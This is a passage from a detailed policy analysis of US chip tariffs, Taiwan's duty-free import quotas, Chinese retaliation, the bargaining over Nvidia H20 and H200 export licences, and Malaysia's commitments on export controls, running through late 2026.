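The administration addresses the delay by exempting some imports by companies that are still building. Under the January 2026 deal between the United States and Taiwan, a Taiwanese company building new American chip capacity may import up to 2.5 times that capacity free of Section 232 duties during the approved construction period. After completion, the limit falls to 1.5 times, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet*. Imports above the construction quota get a reduced rate. In return, Taiwanese companies promised at least $250 billion of direct investment, and Taiwan's government at least $250 billion of credit guarantees.

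Under the two limits, a company that builds American capacity equal to 40% of its American sales never pays the duty. If TSMC sells the equivalent of 100,000 wafers a year in the United States and plans American capacity of 40,000, it can import all 100,000 duty-free during construction. Afterwards it makes 40,000 in Arizona and imports the other 60,000 duty-free.

This is a strong incentive up to 40%, because each American wafer also exempts 1.5 imported ones from tariffs. Beyond 40% the incentive disappears, so the deal would encourage TSMC to build a large American branch but gives it no reason to move most of its production.

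The fact sheet does not specify how to measure capacity. If the quota counts wafers, companies will use it for AI chips first, because those chips save the most duty per wafer, and frontier AI compute could stay untaxed even under a broad tariff. One wafer provides enough dies for roughly 25 large AI chips, worth about $750,000 at $30,000 each, so a 25% duty would be nearly $190,000 per wafer. Wafers for phone or car chips are worth much less. TSMC rarely imports the chips itself, so it might have to decide which of its customers get the exemption.

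Phase 2 may copy this approach. Tom's Hardware reported that Lutnick favours capping each company's duty-free imports based on how much it has committed to produce in the United States, and that officials have discussed a phase-in period. Focus Taiwan reported that the rates and quotas for Taiwan had not been finalised when Taipei described the deal. USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* confirms only that Taiwan will get preferential treatment for chips and chipmaking equipment.

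If companies receive tariff exemptions for promising to invest, someone has to check those promises. At the December groundbreaking, Trump put TSMC's investment at $365 billion, while the company confirmed $265 billion, according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab* (2026). Basing a quota on construction milestones would make it harder to abuse than basing it on announcements, which would reward exaggeration. The "approved construction period" in the Taiwan deal may provide for this.

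### Duties that make American fabs more expensive

The metals tariffs raise the cost of building the factories that the chip tariff is supposed to attract. A fab needs a lot of steel, copper and electrical equipment, and much of it is subject to the metals tariffs, which fabs built in Taiwan don't pay.

Tariffs on chipmaking machines would matter more because the machines are the largest cost and wear out fastest. They are exempt from the July 2026 country tariffs, but Trump's January proclamation allows for "significant" tariffs on them in the second phase. According to the proclamation, the United States cannot make enough advanced lithography and etching tools to meet its own demand.

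In the example above, suppose half of the $16 billion of machines are imported and taxed at 15%. The tariff adds $1.2 billion to the cost of the fab and $240 million to the yearly charge, raising the wafer premium from about 10% to 14%. A tariff on finished chips could still outweigh that increase, but taxing the machines would cancel part of its benefit for no obvious gain. The most sensible design would exempt machines for new American fabs, at least until American toolmakers can supply them.

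### What earlier tariffs did to production

Washing machines are the closest well-studied case of a tariff that brought factories to the United States. Flaaen, Hortaçsu and Tintelnot (2020), in *The Production Relocation and Price Effects of US Trade Policy*, compared washer prices with those of other appliances over three rounds of duties. The United States taxed washers from South Korea and Mexico in 2012, and manufacturers moved production to China. It then taxed washers from China, and production moved to Thailand and Vietnam. Prices hardly rose in either round.

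In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on washers from nearly every country, so manufacturers had few places from which they could export to the United States without paying them. Samsung and LG opened American plants, and washer prices rose by nearly 12%. Dryer prices rose by about as much, even though dryers were not subject to the tariff, because stores sell the two as a pair. Flaaen and colleagues estimate that the tariff created about 1,800 American jobs and cost consumers about $1.5 billion a year, or roughly $815,000 per job per year after subtracting the tariff revenue.

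Samsung and LG announced their plants in 2017, when they could already foresee the tariff, so the threat of it may have contributed to their decision to build. Washing machine factories are also much quicker to build than fabs and don't depend on a packaging plant on another continent. In its first few years, a chip tariff would probably bring less production per dollar buyers pay than the washing machine tariff did.

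The 2018 tariffs on Chinese chips, like the early washer duties, applied to one country. The US International Trade Commission (2023), in *Economic Impact of Section 232 and 301 Tariffs on U.S. Industries*, estimated that the tariffs cut imports of Chinese semiconductors by about 72% in 2021 but raised the value of American production by only about 6%. Much of the trade shifted to other Asian suppliers, a pattern Alfaro and Chor also found across American imports.

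The 2018 tariffs seem to have reduced employment in manufacturing as a whole. *Disentangling the Effects of the 2018–2019 Tariffs on a Globally Connected U.S. Manufacturing Sector* (Flaaen and Pierce, 2019) compares industries by how much the tariffs shielded them from imports, raised the cost of their materials and exposed them to foreign retaliation. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure to each effect was associated with 0.3% more employment from import protection, but 1.1% less from higher material costs and 0.7% less from retaliation.

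A chip tariff could repeat this pattern by protecting a few fabs while raising costs for far more companies that build servers, cars and machinery. Flaaen and Pierce compared industries, so their method can't show the effect on total employment, but their result still makes it hard to justify a broad tariff on the basis of jobs. Security of supply is the better argument for making AI chips in the United States.

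### What American fabs would do for governance

American fabs would reduce the damage from a crisis over Taiwan. If a blockade cut off the island today, the Phoenix fab could keep making dies, but TSMC would have almost nowhere to package them at scale. That should improve once the Arizona packaging plants open, although the chips would still need memory, most of which comes from South Korea. With those plants running, a blockade would leave the AI industry with a smaller supply of advanced chips instead of almost none.

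Making chips in the United States would improve oversight less than one might expect, because BIS already uses its rules on foreign products and foundries to control chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. But inspectors could visit American fabs without another government's permission, and Congress could impose reporting rules on them directly. A chip exported from Arizona to Malaysia would also appear in American export filings, unlike one sent straight from Taiwan.

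A chip made in Arizona for a data centre in Ohio would leave no customs record. Import entries now give regulators some idea of how many advanced chips arrive. If production moved to the United States, the government would need a domestic register of AI chips to replace those entries. It could have required fabs, as a condition of their subsidies, to report the serial number and first buyer of each advanced chip, which would cost little.

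Some also argue that dependence on Taiwan keeps the peace. While American companies need TSMC's Taiwanese fabs, Washington has a strong economic reason to defend the island, and a war would damage China's economy as well. If American fabs could replace Taiwanese ones, the economic reason to defend Taiwan would weaken. This is less worrying for now because, at the planned scale, about 70% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond would remain outside Arizona, mostly in Taiwan. But a tariff that moved all AI chip production to the United States would be more dangerous than one that moved a third of it.

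Concentrating AI chip production in the United States would also give Taiwan less say over how the chips are used. TSMC would still make most of them, so the number of companies to monitor would hardly change.

A broad tariff would raise the price of AI hardware as soon as it took effect, but any governance benefits from new fabs would come years later. The first Arizona packaging plant may open in 2028, and the newest fabs will probably start production around 2030 or after. If the most important decisions about AI come in the next few years, those benefits deserve little weight, and it matters more whether the tariff annoys Taiwan and South Korea while their factories still make nearly all of the hardware.

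## Chinese retaliation and the use of chip controls in trade talks

China has responded to American tariffs with its own since 2018. In 2025 it began to require export licences for some rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and parts of chipmaking machines. Within months, American and Chinese officials were trading concessions on tariffs, rare earths and AI chip controls. Earlier American administrations had mostly kept chip controls out of trade talks.

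### Counter-tariffs that missed AI chips

In April 2025 China matched Trump's country tariffs step by step, raising its rate on all American goods from 34% to 125% within a week. On 11 April, the day China announced the 125% rate, the China Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, told importers to declare a chip's country of origin as the place where its wafer was made, regardless of who designed the chip or where it was packaged.

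Under that ruling, a chip Nvidia designed in California and TSMC made in Taiwan counted as Taiwanese, so the counter-tariff did not apply. A processor Intel made in Arizona was subject to the full 125%. On an Nvidia chip priced at $12,000, the ruling saved the buyer $15,000. China was sparing the chips it could not easily replace, and later that month importers reported that customs had also stopped charging the duty on some American-made chips, though not on memory.

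The ruling puts American fabs at a disadvantage. China treats a die made in Phoenix as American even if TSMC packages it in Taiwan. If the counter-tariffs returned to 125%, Nvidia would want to supply Chinese customers from Taiwan and sell Arizona's output elsewhere. That matters little while Nvidia sells so few advanced chips to China, but it gives chipmakers another reason not to move all their production to the United States.

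### The measures that do reach AI hardware

China's non-tariff responses have affected AI hardware more than its tariffs have. The table lists each one beside the American step that came just before it.

| Date | Chinese measure | Preceding US step | Effect on AI hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ban on Micron products in critical infrastructure | Chip controls of October 2022 | Server memory |
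| 3 December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Wider controls on memory and chipmaking tools, one day earlier | Indirect, through power and optical parts |
| 9 December 2024 | Antitrust investigation of Nvidia | The same controls, one week earlier | Legal pressure on the main seller |
| 4 April 2025 | Tariff on all American goods | Country tariffs, two days earlier | Almost none, because of the origin ruling |
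| 4 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | Country tariffs, two days earlier | Parts for chipmaking tools |
| 9 October 2025 | Much wider rare-earth controls | Subsidiaries rule, ten days earlier | Direct, because they covered advanced chips |
| 5 August 2026 | Drone export controls, a review of imported printers, action against six US entities | Restrictions on Chinese companies | None |

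China's April 2025 licence requirements for rare earth exports quickly disrupted supplies, threatening factory production in the United States and Europe (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). Car factories were affected before chip plants, which keep stocks and use only small amounts of rare earths, such as yttrium to coat the inside of etching machines.

The October 2025 controls went much further. China planned to require a licence for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would have reviewed each application to use the materials in making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, which includes every advanced AI chip. They could have delayed supplies for an American chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan on Dutch machines. The United States claims similar reach over foreign factories through its foreign direct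 product rule. China suspended these controls in November 2025, before most of them had taken effect.

Micron never recovered its Chinese server business after the 2023 ban, and Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20's security, announced a preliminary finding in September 2025 that the company had broken antitrust law, and told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip. After the truce that autumn, the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies.

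China's retaliation in August 2026, reported in China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026), covered no AI hardware. The omission may have been deliberate, since the measures came seven weeks before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington.

### How chip controls entered the bargain

In April 2025, a week after Trump announced the country tariffs, the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which amounted to a ban. The H20 has about one-seventh of the H200's processing performance. The administration reversed the decision three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

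Rare earths explain much of the reversal. In Geneva in May, the two governments cut their tariffs for 90 days, but Washington soon accused Beijing of holding back rare-earth licences and responded by restricting sales of chip design software, ethane and aircraft engine parts to China. In London in June, negotiators agreed to lift those restrictions in return for rare earths, and the software ban ended in early July. Less than two weeks later, the administration allowed H20 sales again. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of the deal on rare-earth magnets.

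In August Trump asked Nvidia for 20% of its revenue from H20 sales to China and accepted 15%, according to his account of a conversation with the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, quoted by the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group. One Wall Street firm expected the arrangement to raise about $2 billion, which implies sales of roughly $13 billion. *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street’s sky-high expectations, but the stock fell* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Nvidia had sold no H20s to China-based customers in the quarter to July. H20 sales the next quarter were about $50 million, according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), so the government's share would have been $7.5 million at most. Sales were low mainly because of Beijing's warnings, though the legal details of the charge were also unsettled in August, as Fortune (2025) reported.

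On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the subsidiaries rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Stakes are combined, so a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would be covered. The rule changed little for finished AI chips, because overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy them. It mattered more for the tools, parts and software that Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei could buy through unlisted affiliates to make their own AI chips.

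China announced its wider rare-earth controls ten days later, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff the day after that. On 30 October Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to the trade truce. The United States suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year and lowered its tariffs. China paused the new rare-earth controls, resumed buying soybeans and promised to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

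Then, on 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25% fee, and that AMD could do the same with the MI325X, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' analyses. Lawfare, an American journal of national security law, writes that Intel was to have a similar arrangement. In four months the administration had gone from allowing sales of a weak chip to allowing one with nearly seven times its processing performance.

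| When | What Washington gave up | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| June and July 2025 | Ban on chip design software, then the H20 ban | Rare-earth licences |
| August 2025 | No further concession | 15% of H20 revenue |
| October 2025 | Subsidiaries rule for a year, and some tariffs | Pause in rare-earth controls, soybean purchases, action on fentanyl |
| December 2025 | H200 ban | 25% charge |

The biggest concession for AI, allowing H200 sales to China, came after the truce, and the only visible return was money. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also credits the decision to months of lobbying by Huang. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a different reason in its January announcement, saying that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

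The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reports that former American officials were concerned that the government was negotiating security decisions in return for trade concessions or revenue. They thought this contradicted its past practice of rejecting China's attempts to make such deals.

### An export charge collected at import

The US Constitution forbids the federal government to tax goods exported from any state. The Supreme Court has read this as a ban on any tax that directly burdens the export process, according to heise online's *AI Chips for China*. The government can charge exporters a fee for a service, but the fee has to be in proportion to that service. In 1998 the Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo. A 15% or 25% share of Nvidia's revenue would have the same weakness. Lawfare argues that these revenue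 shares are also illegal under the 2018 export control law, which does not let BIS charge fees for licences.

An import duty avoids the problem, at least in form. The January 2026 chip tariff collects the H200 charge in four steps:

1. TSMC makes and packages the chip in Taiwan.
2. An importer brings it into the United States and pays 25%.
3. An independent American laboratory tests the chip.
4. The exporter ships it to China under a BIS licence and cannot reclaim the duty.

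Nvidia would otherwise fly the chips straight from Taiwan to China, but applications to do that still face a presumption of denial (Covington, *US Commerce Department revises license review policy*, 2026).

The duty's legal weakness is that it falls mainly on exports. It allows no refund and exempts what the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* calls a "broad range of domestic uses". Trump justified the tariff partly as a way to reduce reliance on imported chips, yet the licence policy makes Nvidia import chips that no American will use. A court that looked at how the duty works in practice might call it an export tax. The government could reply that the duty applies to foreign goods before their export begins, and that Section 232 gives the president wide discretion.

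A court may not decide for a long time. Nvidia has the clearest grounds to sue the government but needs licences from it. Lawfare argues that states could also sue.

The duty may also raise much less than a quarter of sales revenue. If Nvidia imports the chips itself and declares only what it paid its manufacturers, the $1,875 duty in the earlier example is about 6% of the $30,000 sale price.

### What China has bought

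By May 2026, Washington had cleared about 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the H200. In July, a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other firms were among those with newer approvals to buy Nvidia or AMD chips, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler told Congress that month that exports so far were "minimal".

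The delay was on the Chinese side, where every purchase needed approval from the state planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The first real deliveries, of about 10,000 chips each to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August. Regulators told buyers to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland and pointed them to Hong Kong.

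By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Running them all there would take roughly 860 megawatts, more than the city can spare. On 17 November Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned that month, said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping any. She did not say why shipments had stopped or whether the halt was permanent.

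| H200s for China | Number |
|---|---|
| Most that ten licensed firms could buy, at 100,000 each | 1,000,000 |
| In Hong Kong, early November 2026 | 600,000 |
| Total that Beijing was reportedly ready to approve in July | Under 200,000 |
| Implied by Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October, at $30,000 each | 80,000 |
| In mainland China, by Grunewald's estimate | 40,000 |

At $30,000 a chip, the Hong Kong stockpile would be worth about $18 billion. That is far more than Nvidia reported selling, so Nvidia or its partners probably still own most of it. If the chips passed through the United States, as the licence terms require, the US Treasury has already collected duty on them, even if Beijing never lets them in. That duty could total between $1.1 billion and $4.5 billion, depending on the chips' declared value.

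### Chinese chips in place of Nvidia's

Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese AI chips. In late 2025 it told state-funded data centres to use only domestic ones. In July 2026, according to a report cited by AsiaOne, officials were ready to let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but wanted them to use Chinese chips first for inference (running finished models). Chinese chips are weakest at training, so the policy protects domestic suppliers without cutting Chinese developers off from the foreign chips they most need.

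Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. James (2026) concluded in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the August deliveries came too late because Chinese suppliers already had the market. But the market research firm IDC estimated that Chinese suppliers accounted for only about two-fifths of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, and Nvidia still for slightly more than half. Huang's figure probably covers only new sales of Nvidia's advanced chips, while IDC also counts weaker models.

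Chinese buyers still want Nvidia hardware. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. That is nearly 15 times what Nvidia earned from licensed H200-generation sales in its latest quarter.

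The usual argument for selling the H200 to China is that Chinese companies will have less reason to build their own chips if they can buy American ones. This has not yet been tested because Beijing has limited H200 imports regardless of what Washington allowed. The sales have therefore done little to slow China's shift to domestic chips, and they have also added little to its computing power. Forty thousand H200s are about 6% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

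The risk that the American or Chinese government will cut off access to Nvidia chips pushes Chinese buyers towards Huawei. American tariffs have little to do with this, since Chinese companies don't pay them on chips they install at home. The tariffs add to the risk only if they make either government's decisions more erratic.

### Three summits and a November rule

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings produced a Board of Trade and a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China's planned cuts are mostly for farm goods, medical equipment and raw materials (The Straits Times, 2026, *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks*), so they would do little for AI hardware.

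In September the two governments also extended the truce from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not promise a larger deal by then, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The extension keeps the Busan arrangement in place, probably including the suspension of the subsidiaries rule.

The truce has weakened enforcement. As of July 2026, the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. AsiaOne cited a report that the department had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek and the memory chip maker ChangXin, to avoid escalating tensions. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip".

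It has also brought an agreement that people who want international rules on AI should value. At the Washington summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They probably would not have agreed to this in April 2025, when tariffs were above 100% on both sides.

On 16 November the administration issued the November 2026 chip rule, which restricts the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced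 semiconductors*, 2026). The summit was still warm, and Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power.

There are two plausible explanations for the timing. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, notes that Trump often takes or threatens action on technology before such meetings, which suggests that the rule was partly meant as leverage. It also says that the Commerce Department was trying to look tough after press reports that it had ignored smuggling, and that Lutnick was under pressure to strengthen the controls.

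The rule's timing would make it easy to trade away. The truce ends on 10 January, public comments on the rule close on 19 January, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February to get a licence. The administration could soften the rule in that period and describe the change as a response to comments. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

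### Did tariffs put the controls on the table?

The case against the tariffs rests on China's response in April 2025 and the American concessions that followed. Trump announced the country tariffs on 2 April, and two days later China required licences for seven rare earths. The resulting shortages led to talks in London, where American negotiators agreed to lift the ban on chip design software, and the US lifted the H20 ban soon after. China had objected to chip controls for years without getting a significant one lifted. On this account, the tariffs provoked China into using its strongest leverage, and Washington lifted chip controls in exchange for relief from the shortages.

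Export controls seem to be at more risk when the president is also negotiating a trade deal, and the earlier trade war gives this some support. In April 2018, as the first tariffs on China approached, the Commerce Department banned American sales to ZTE, which would have put the company out of business. Trump reversed the ban within three months, after an appeal from Xi, though ZTE also paid a large fine.

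The other Chinese measures in the table support the opposing case. China barred Micron from critical infrastructure in 2023, and in December 2024 it banned gallium and germanium sales to the United States one day after new chip controls. Neither measure followed a new tariff. The October 2025 rare-earth controls, the most dangerous of the measures for AI chips, came ten days after the subsidiaries rule. China had the means and motive to contest the chip controls, and it would probably have used rare earths against them sooner or later.

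If so, tariffs gave Washington something else to offer at Busan, where it lowered them and withdrew its threat of an additional 100% tariff. Without tariffs, it would have had only export controls to trade for rare earths, and it might have had to give up more than a one-year suspension of the subsidiaries rule.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because a tariff helps in bargaining only if the other side expects it to last. The truce survived the Supreme Court's decision in February 2026 to strike down the emergency tariffs. When China agreed to extend the truce in September, the replacement tariff on most Chinese goods was 12.5%, on top of the older Section 301 duties. China neither asked for new concessions nor went back to restricting rare earths, which suggests that the truce now depends more on each side's fear of the other's export controls than on tariffs. Scott Kennedy of CSIS,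 whom Ganglani quotes, also thinks both sides have shifted their focus from tariffs to export controls.

The evidence is mixed. The April 2025 tariffs probably led the United States to lift its software and H20 bans, or at least to lift them earlier. They don't explain why it backed down on the subsidiaries rule, which itself provoked Chinese retaliation, and they explain the H200 decision even less. By December 2025 Washington had the truce it wanted, and it allowed H200 sales to China in return for revenue and after lobbying. A president who disliked tariffs could have made the same choice.

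The H20 concession led to few sales, with Chinese companies buying only about $50 million of the chips in the following quarter. But it did lasting damage to the idea that chip controls are not negotiable. Chinese officials now have reason to answer each new control with pressure on rare earth supplies, and foreign companies asked to comply with a control may wonder whether it will be lifted at the next summit.

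### What tariffs have bought before

The best test of what tariffs can get from China is the Phase One deal, which Trump signed in January 2020. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than at its 2017 rate. Chad Bown, a trade economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, tracked the purchases each month and published the result in *China bought none of the extra $200 billion of US exports in Trump's trade deal* (2022).

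China's target was $502 billion, $200 billion more than two years of purchases at the 2017 level (about $302 billion). It bought about $289 billion, which was 57% of the target and $13 billion less than it would have bought at the 2017 rate. Purchases of farm goods came closest to their target, at 83%, and energy purchases fell furthest short, at 37%. American tariffs on Chinese goods averaged about 19% throughout, so Washington had not given up its leverage.

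The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, as does the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX, since China had been expected to buy aircraft. The targets were also very ambitious. Still, chips and chipmaking equipment were among the few categories that grew, and much of that growth probably came from Chinese companies stocking up before American controls tightened.

The Phase One trade deal kept export controls separate from China's purchases of American goods. The United States cut Huawei off from foreign-made chips in May 2020 and put SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, on the Entity List that December. China did not restrict rare earths in response to either, although tariffs were high. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that tariffs make controls negotiable. But the 2025 tariffs were several times higher, and by then China had built a modern licensing system it could use quickly.

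China is keeping more of its promises this time, at least on soybeans, the most visible item. Bessent said in September 2026 that China was meeting its pledge to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. The United States sold China about 27 million tonnes in 2024, before the new tariffs, so the pledge mostly restores trade that the dispute had interrupted. The pause in China's rare-earth controls is worth more to American industry, but it too restores access that China restricted in 2025.

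Chinese soybean purchases are a poor return for lifting a chip control. If China stops buying, American farmers lose a season's sales and Washington can raise tariffs again, but tariffs cannot recover chips that China has already received.

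## Tariff pressure on partner and transit countries

The chip controls target China but depend on other governments to work. American officials can't search a warehouse in Johor without Malaysia's consent, and a foreign toolmaker that sells to China can undo an American ban.

Washington needs the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking tools. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon make much of the other equipment in an advanced fab. Taiwan and South Korea matter for their chips and memory. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand matter because chips pass through them, and Washington mainly wants customs checks, company records and prosecutions from them.

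Helping usually costs these countries money. ASML gives up Chinese orders, and a Malaysian landlord gives up Chinese tenants.

### The argument for using tariffs

Nearly every government cares about access to the American market. Malaysia sold the United States RM198.65 billion of goods in 2024, about $43 billion. Chip licences worry data centre operators, but a tariff also worries furniture and glove makers, so it gets the prime minister's attention much faster. A tariff can also put pressure on a transit country that buys few AI chips and would lose little if Washington withheld them.

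Tariffs also bring governments into negotiations where Washington can ask for other things. The threat of tariffs led Malaysia to sign a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025 that includes promises about export controls. Malaysia's trade ministry explained in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (MITI, 2025) that without a deal it expected a tariff of 24% or more on Malaysian goods and high Section 232 duties on semiconductors.

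### What Malaysia promised

The table sets out the relevant terms from MITI's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*.

| Article | Commitment | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Malaysia answers US import restrictions on other countries with "a measure with equivalent restrictive effect" | It may agree a timeline with Washington instead |
| 5.2(1) | Malaysia will "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" | Through its own regulatory process |
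| 5.2(2) | Malaysia cooperates on the Entity List "with a view to restricting transactions" | Consistent with Malaysian law |
| 5.2(4) | The United States "may take such cooperation into account" when it runs its export controls | No obligation to do so |
| 5.3(2) | Malaysia will "adopt and effectively enforce measures to combat transshipment" that evades US duties | In line with Malaysian law |
| 7.4 | Neither side gives up the right to impose more tariffs | None |

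Article 5.2(1) is the strongest of these for chip controls. It also obliges Malaysia to stop its companies from "backfilling", or selling what American companies may not. Read literally, the article would have required Malaysia to copy American limits on selling advanced chips to Chinese-owned firms in Kuala Lumpur. It is less clear whether "in force" covers controls that Washington adopted after the signing, such as the November 2026 chip rule.

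The Malaysian government read the article much more narrowly. A week after the signing, MITI said publicly that the article "merely states that Malaysia and the U.S. will cooperate" on sensitive goods, subject to Malaysian law. American officials could hardly rely on a promise that Malaysia had already interpreted this way.

Washington's commitment was weak too. Article 7.4 let it raise tariffs for economic or national security reasons, so Malaysia could face higher ones even if it kept every promise. The agreement also covers beef and dairy, halal rules, cheese names and nuclear fuel purchases. If Malaysia fell short of its chip commitments, Washington would have to decide whether the breach was worth reopening the rest of the agreement.

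Other deals from the same period have similar but looser language. Indonesia's July 2025 joint statement with the United States commits both countries to cooperate on export controls. In the European Union's August 2025 statement, the EU plans to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The United States will try to make those exports easier once the requirements are in place, an incentive that doesn't depend on a tariff.

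### After the Supreme Court ruling

The Malaysian agreement was to take effect 60 days after both sides confirmed that they had completed their legal procedures. It met strong opposition in Malaysia, which never ratified it, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*.

The Supreme Court then struck down the emergency tariffs. Less than four weeks later, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said of the agreement, "It is not on hold. It is no longer there, it's null and void" (The Star, *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling*, 2026). RANE's *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026) noted that neither government had sent a written notice ending the agreement, which left its legal status unclear. The agreement had never entered into force, so Malaysia had never been bound by its promise to align with American export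 controls.

The US and Malaysian governments both still use their agreement when it suits them. In November 2026 USTR proposed a tariff of up to 18% on Malaysian goods and said it might raise this to 25% if it was unhappy with the consultations or with Malaysia's commitments under the agreement. Johari, who had called the agreement void in March, answered that total tariffs should not exceed the 19% it set (Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026)). The Straits Times' *US moots tariffs of up to 20% on S’pore goods* (2026) reports that an American official also counted Malaysia's 19% among the caps that the new tariffs would respect.

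The increase from 18% to 25% comes closest to a tariff that could enforce the export control clause, because the clause is one of the commitments USTR could review. But USTR's complaint is about excess factory capacity, and nobody has publicly linked the higher rate to chips.

### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025, three months before Malaysia signed its trade agreement with the United States, its trade ministry announced that exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips would need a permit. The ministry wanted to "close regulatory gaps" while Malaysia considered adding the chips to its list of strategic goods, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025).

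The directive behind the announcement is narrower. It relies on a catch-all provision in a 2010 law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, as Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains. It works like this:

1. An exporter checks whether the chip meets the performance thresholds, which Malaysia largely copied from the American rules.
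2. If the exporter knows or has reason to suspect that the chip may serve a weapons programme, or a party involved in one, it must notify the ministry at least 30 days ahead.
3. The ministry decides whether the shipment needs a permit.
4. An application for a permit must include a re-export licence from the chip's country of origin.

The last step could help enforce American licences at a Malaysian port, because an exporter without one could not complete the application. But exporters only reach that step if they suspect a link to weapons. Someone sending servers to a Chinese company to train a chatbot could argue that the rule doesn't apply, and Baker McKenzie questioned how closely the ministry would look at such sales.

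It is unclear whether tariffs produced Malaysia's permit rule for US AI chips. On 7 July 2025 Trump told Malaysia that its goods would face a 25% tariff from August, and the rate came down to 19% about two weeks after the permit announcement. This timing fits the idea that Malaysia was trying to please Washington before a tariff decision. But the announcement also came soon after reports that Washington might restrict AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, and *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control* (Chee, 2025) linked the rule to those reports. Singapore had also charged three men earlier that year over servers that went on to Malaysia.

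The threat to chip sales looks like the better explanation. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* reports that the ministry presented the directive as a way to stop people evading controls on American chips. The directive's technical categories also mirror the American ones. A country worried mainly about the tariff could have offered more obvious things, such as aircraft orders and lower duties on American goods, and Malaysia offered those too. The tariff may still have affected the timing.

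The rule also outlasted the tariff. The WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) records that Malaysia notified the rule to the World Trade Organization on 17 July 2026, four months after declaring the trade agreement void. This is only modest evidence, since such notifications are routine and Malaysia still faced other American tariffs. The entry describes AI chips as "unlisted strategic goods", so they were apparently still not on the list a year after the ministry promised to review it, and the weak trigger remained.

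### Import restrictions as a penalty

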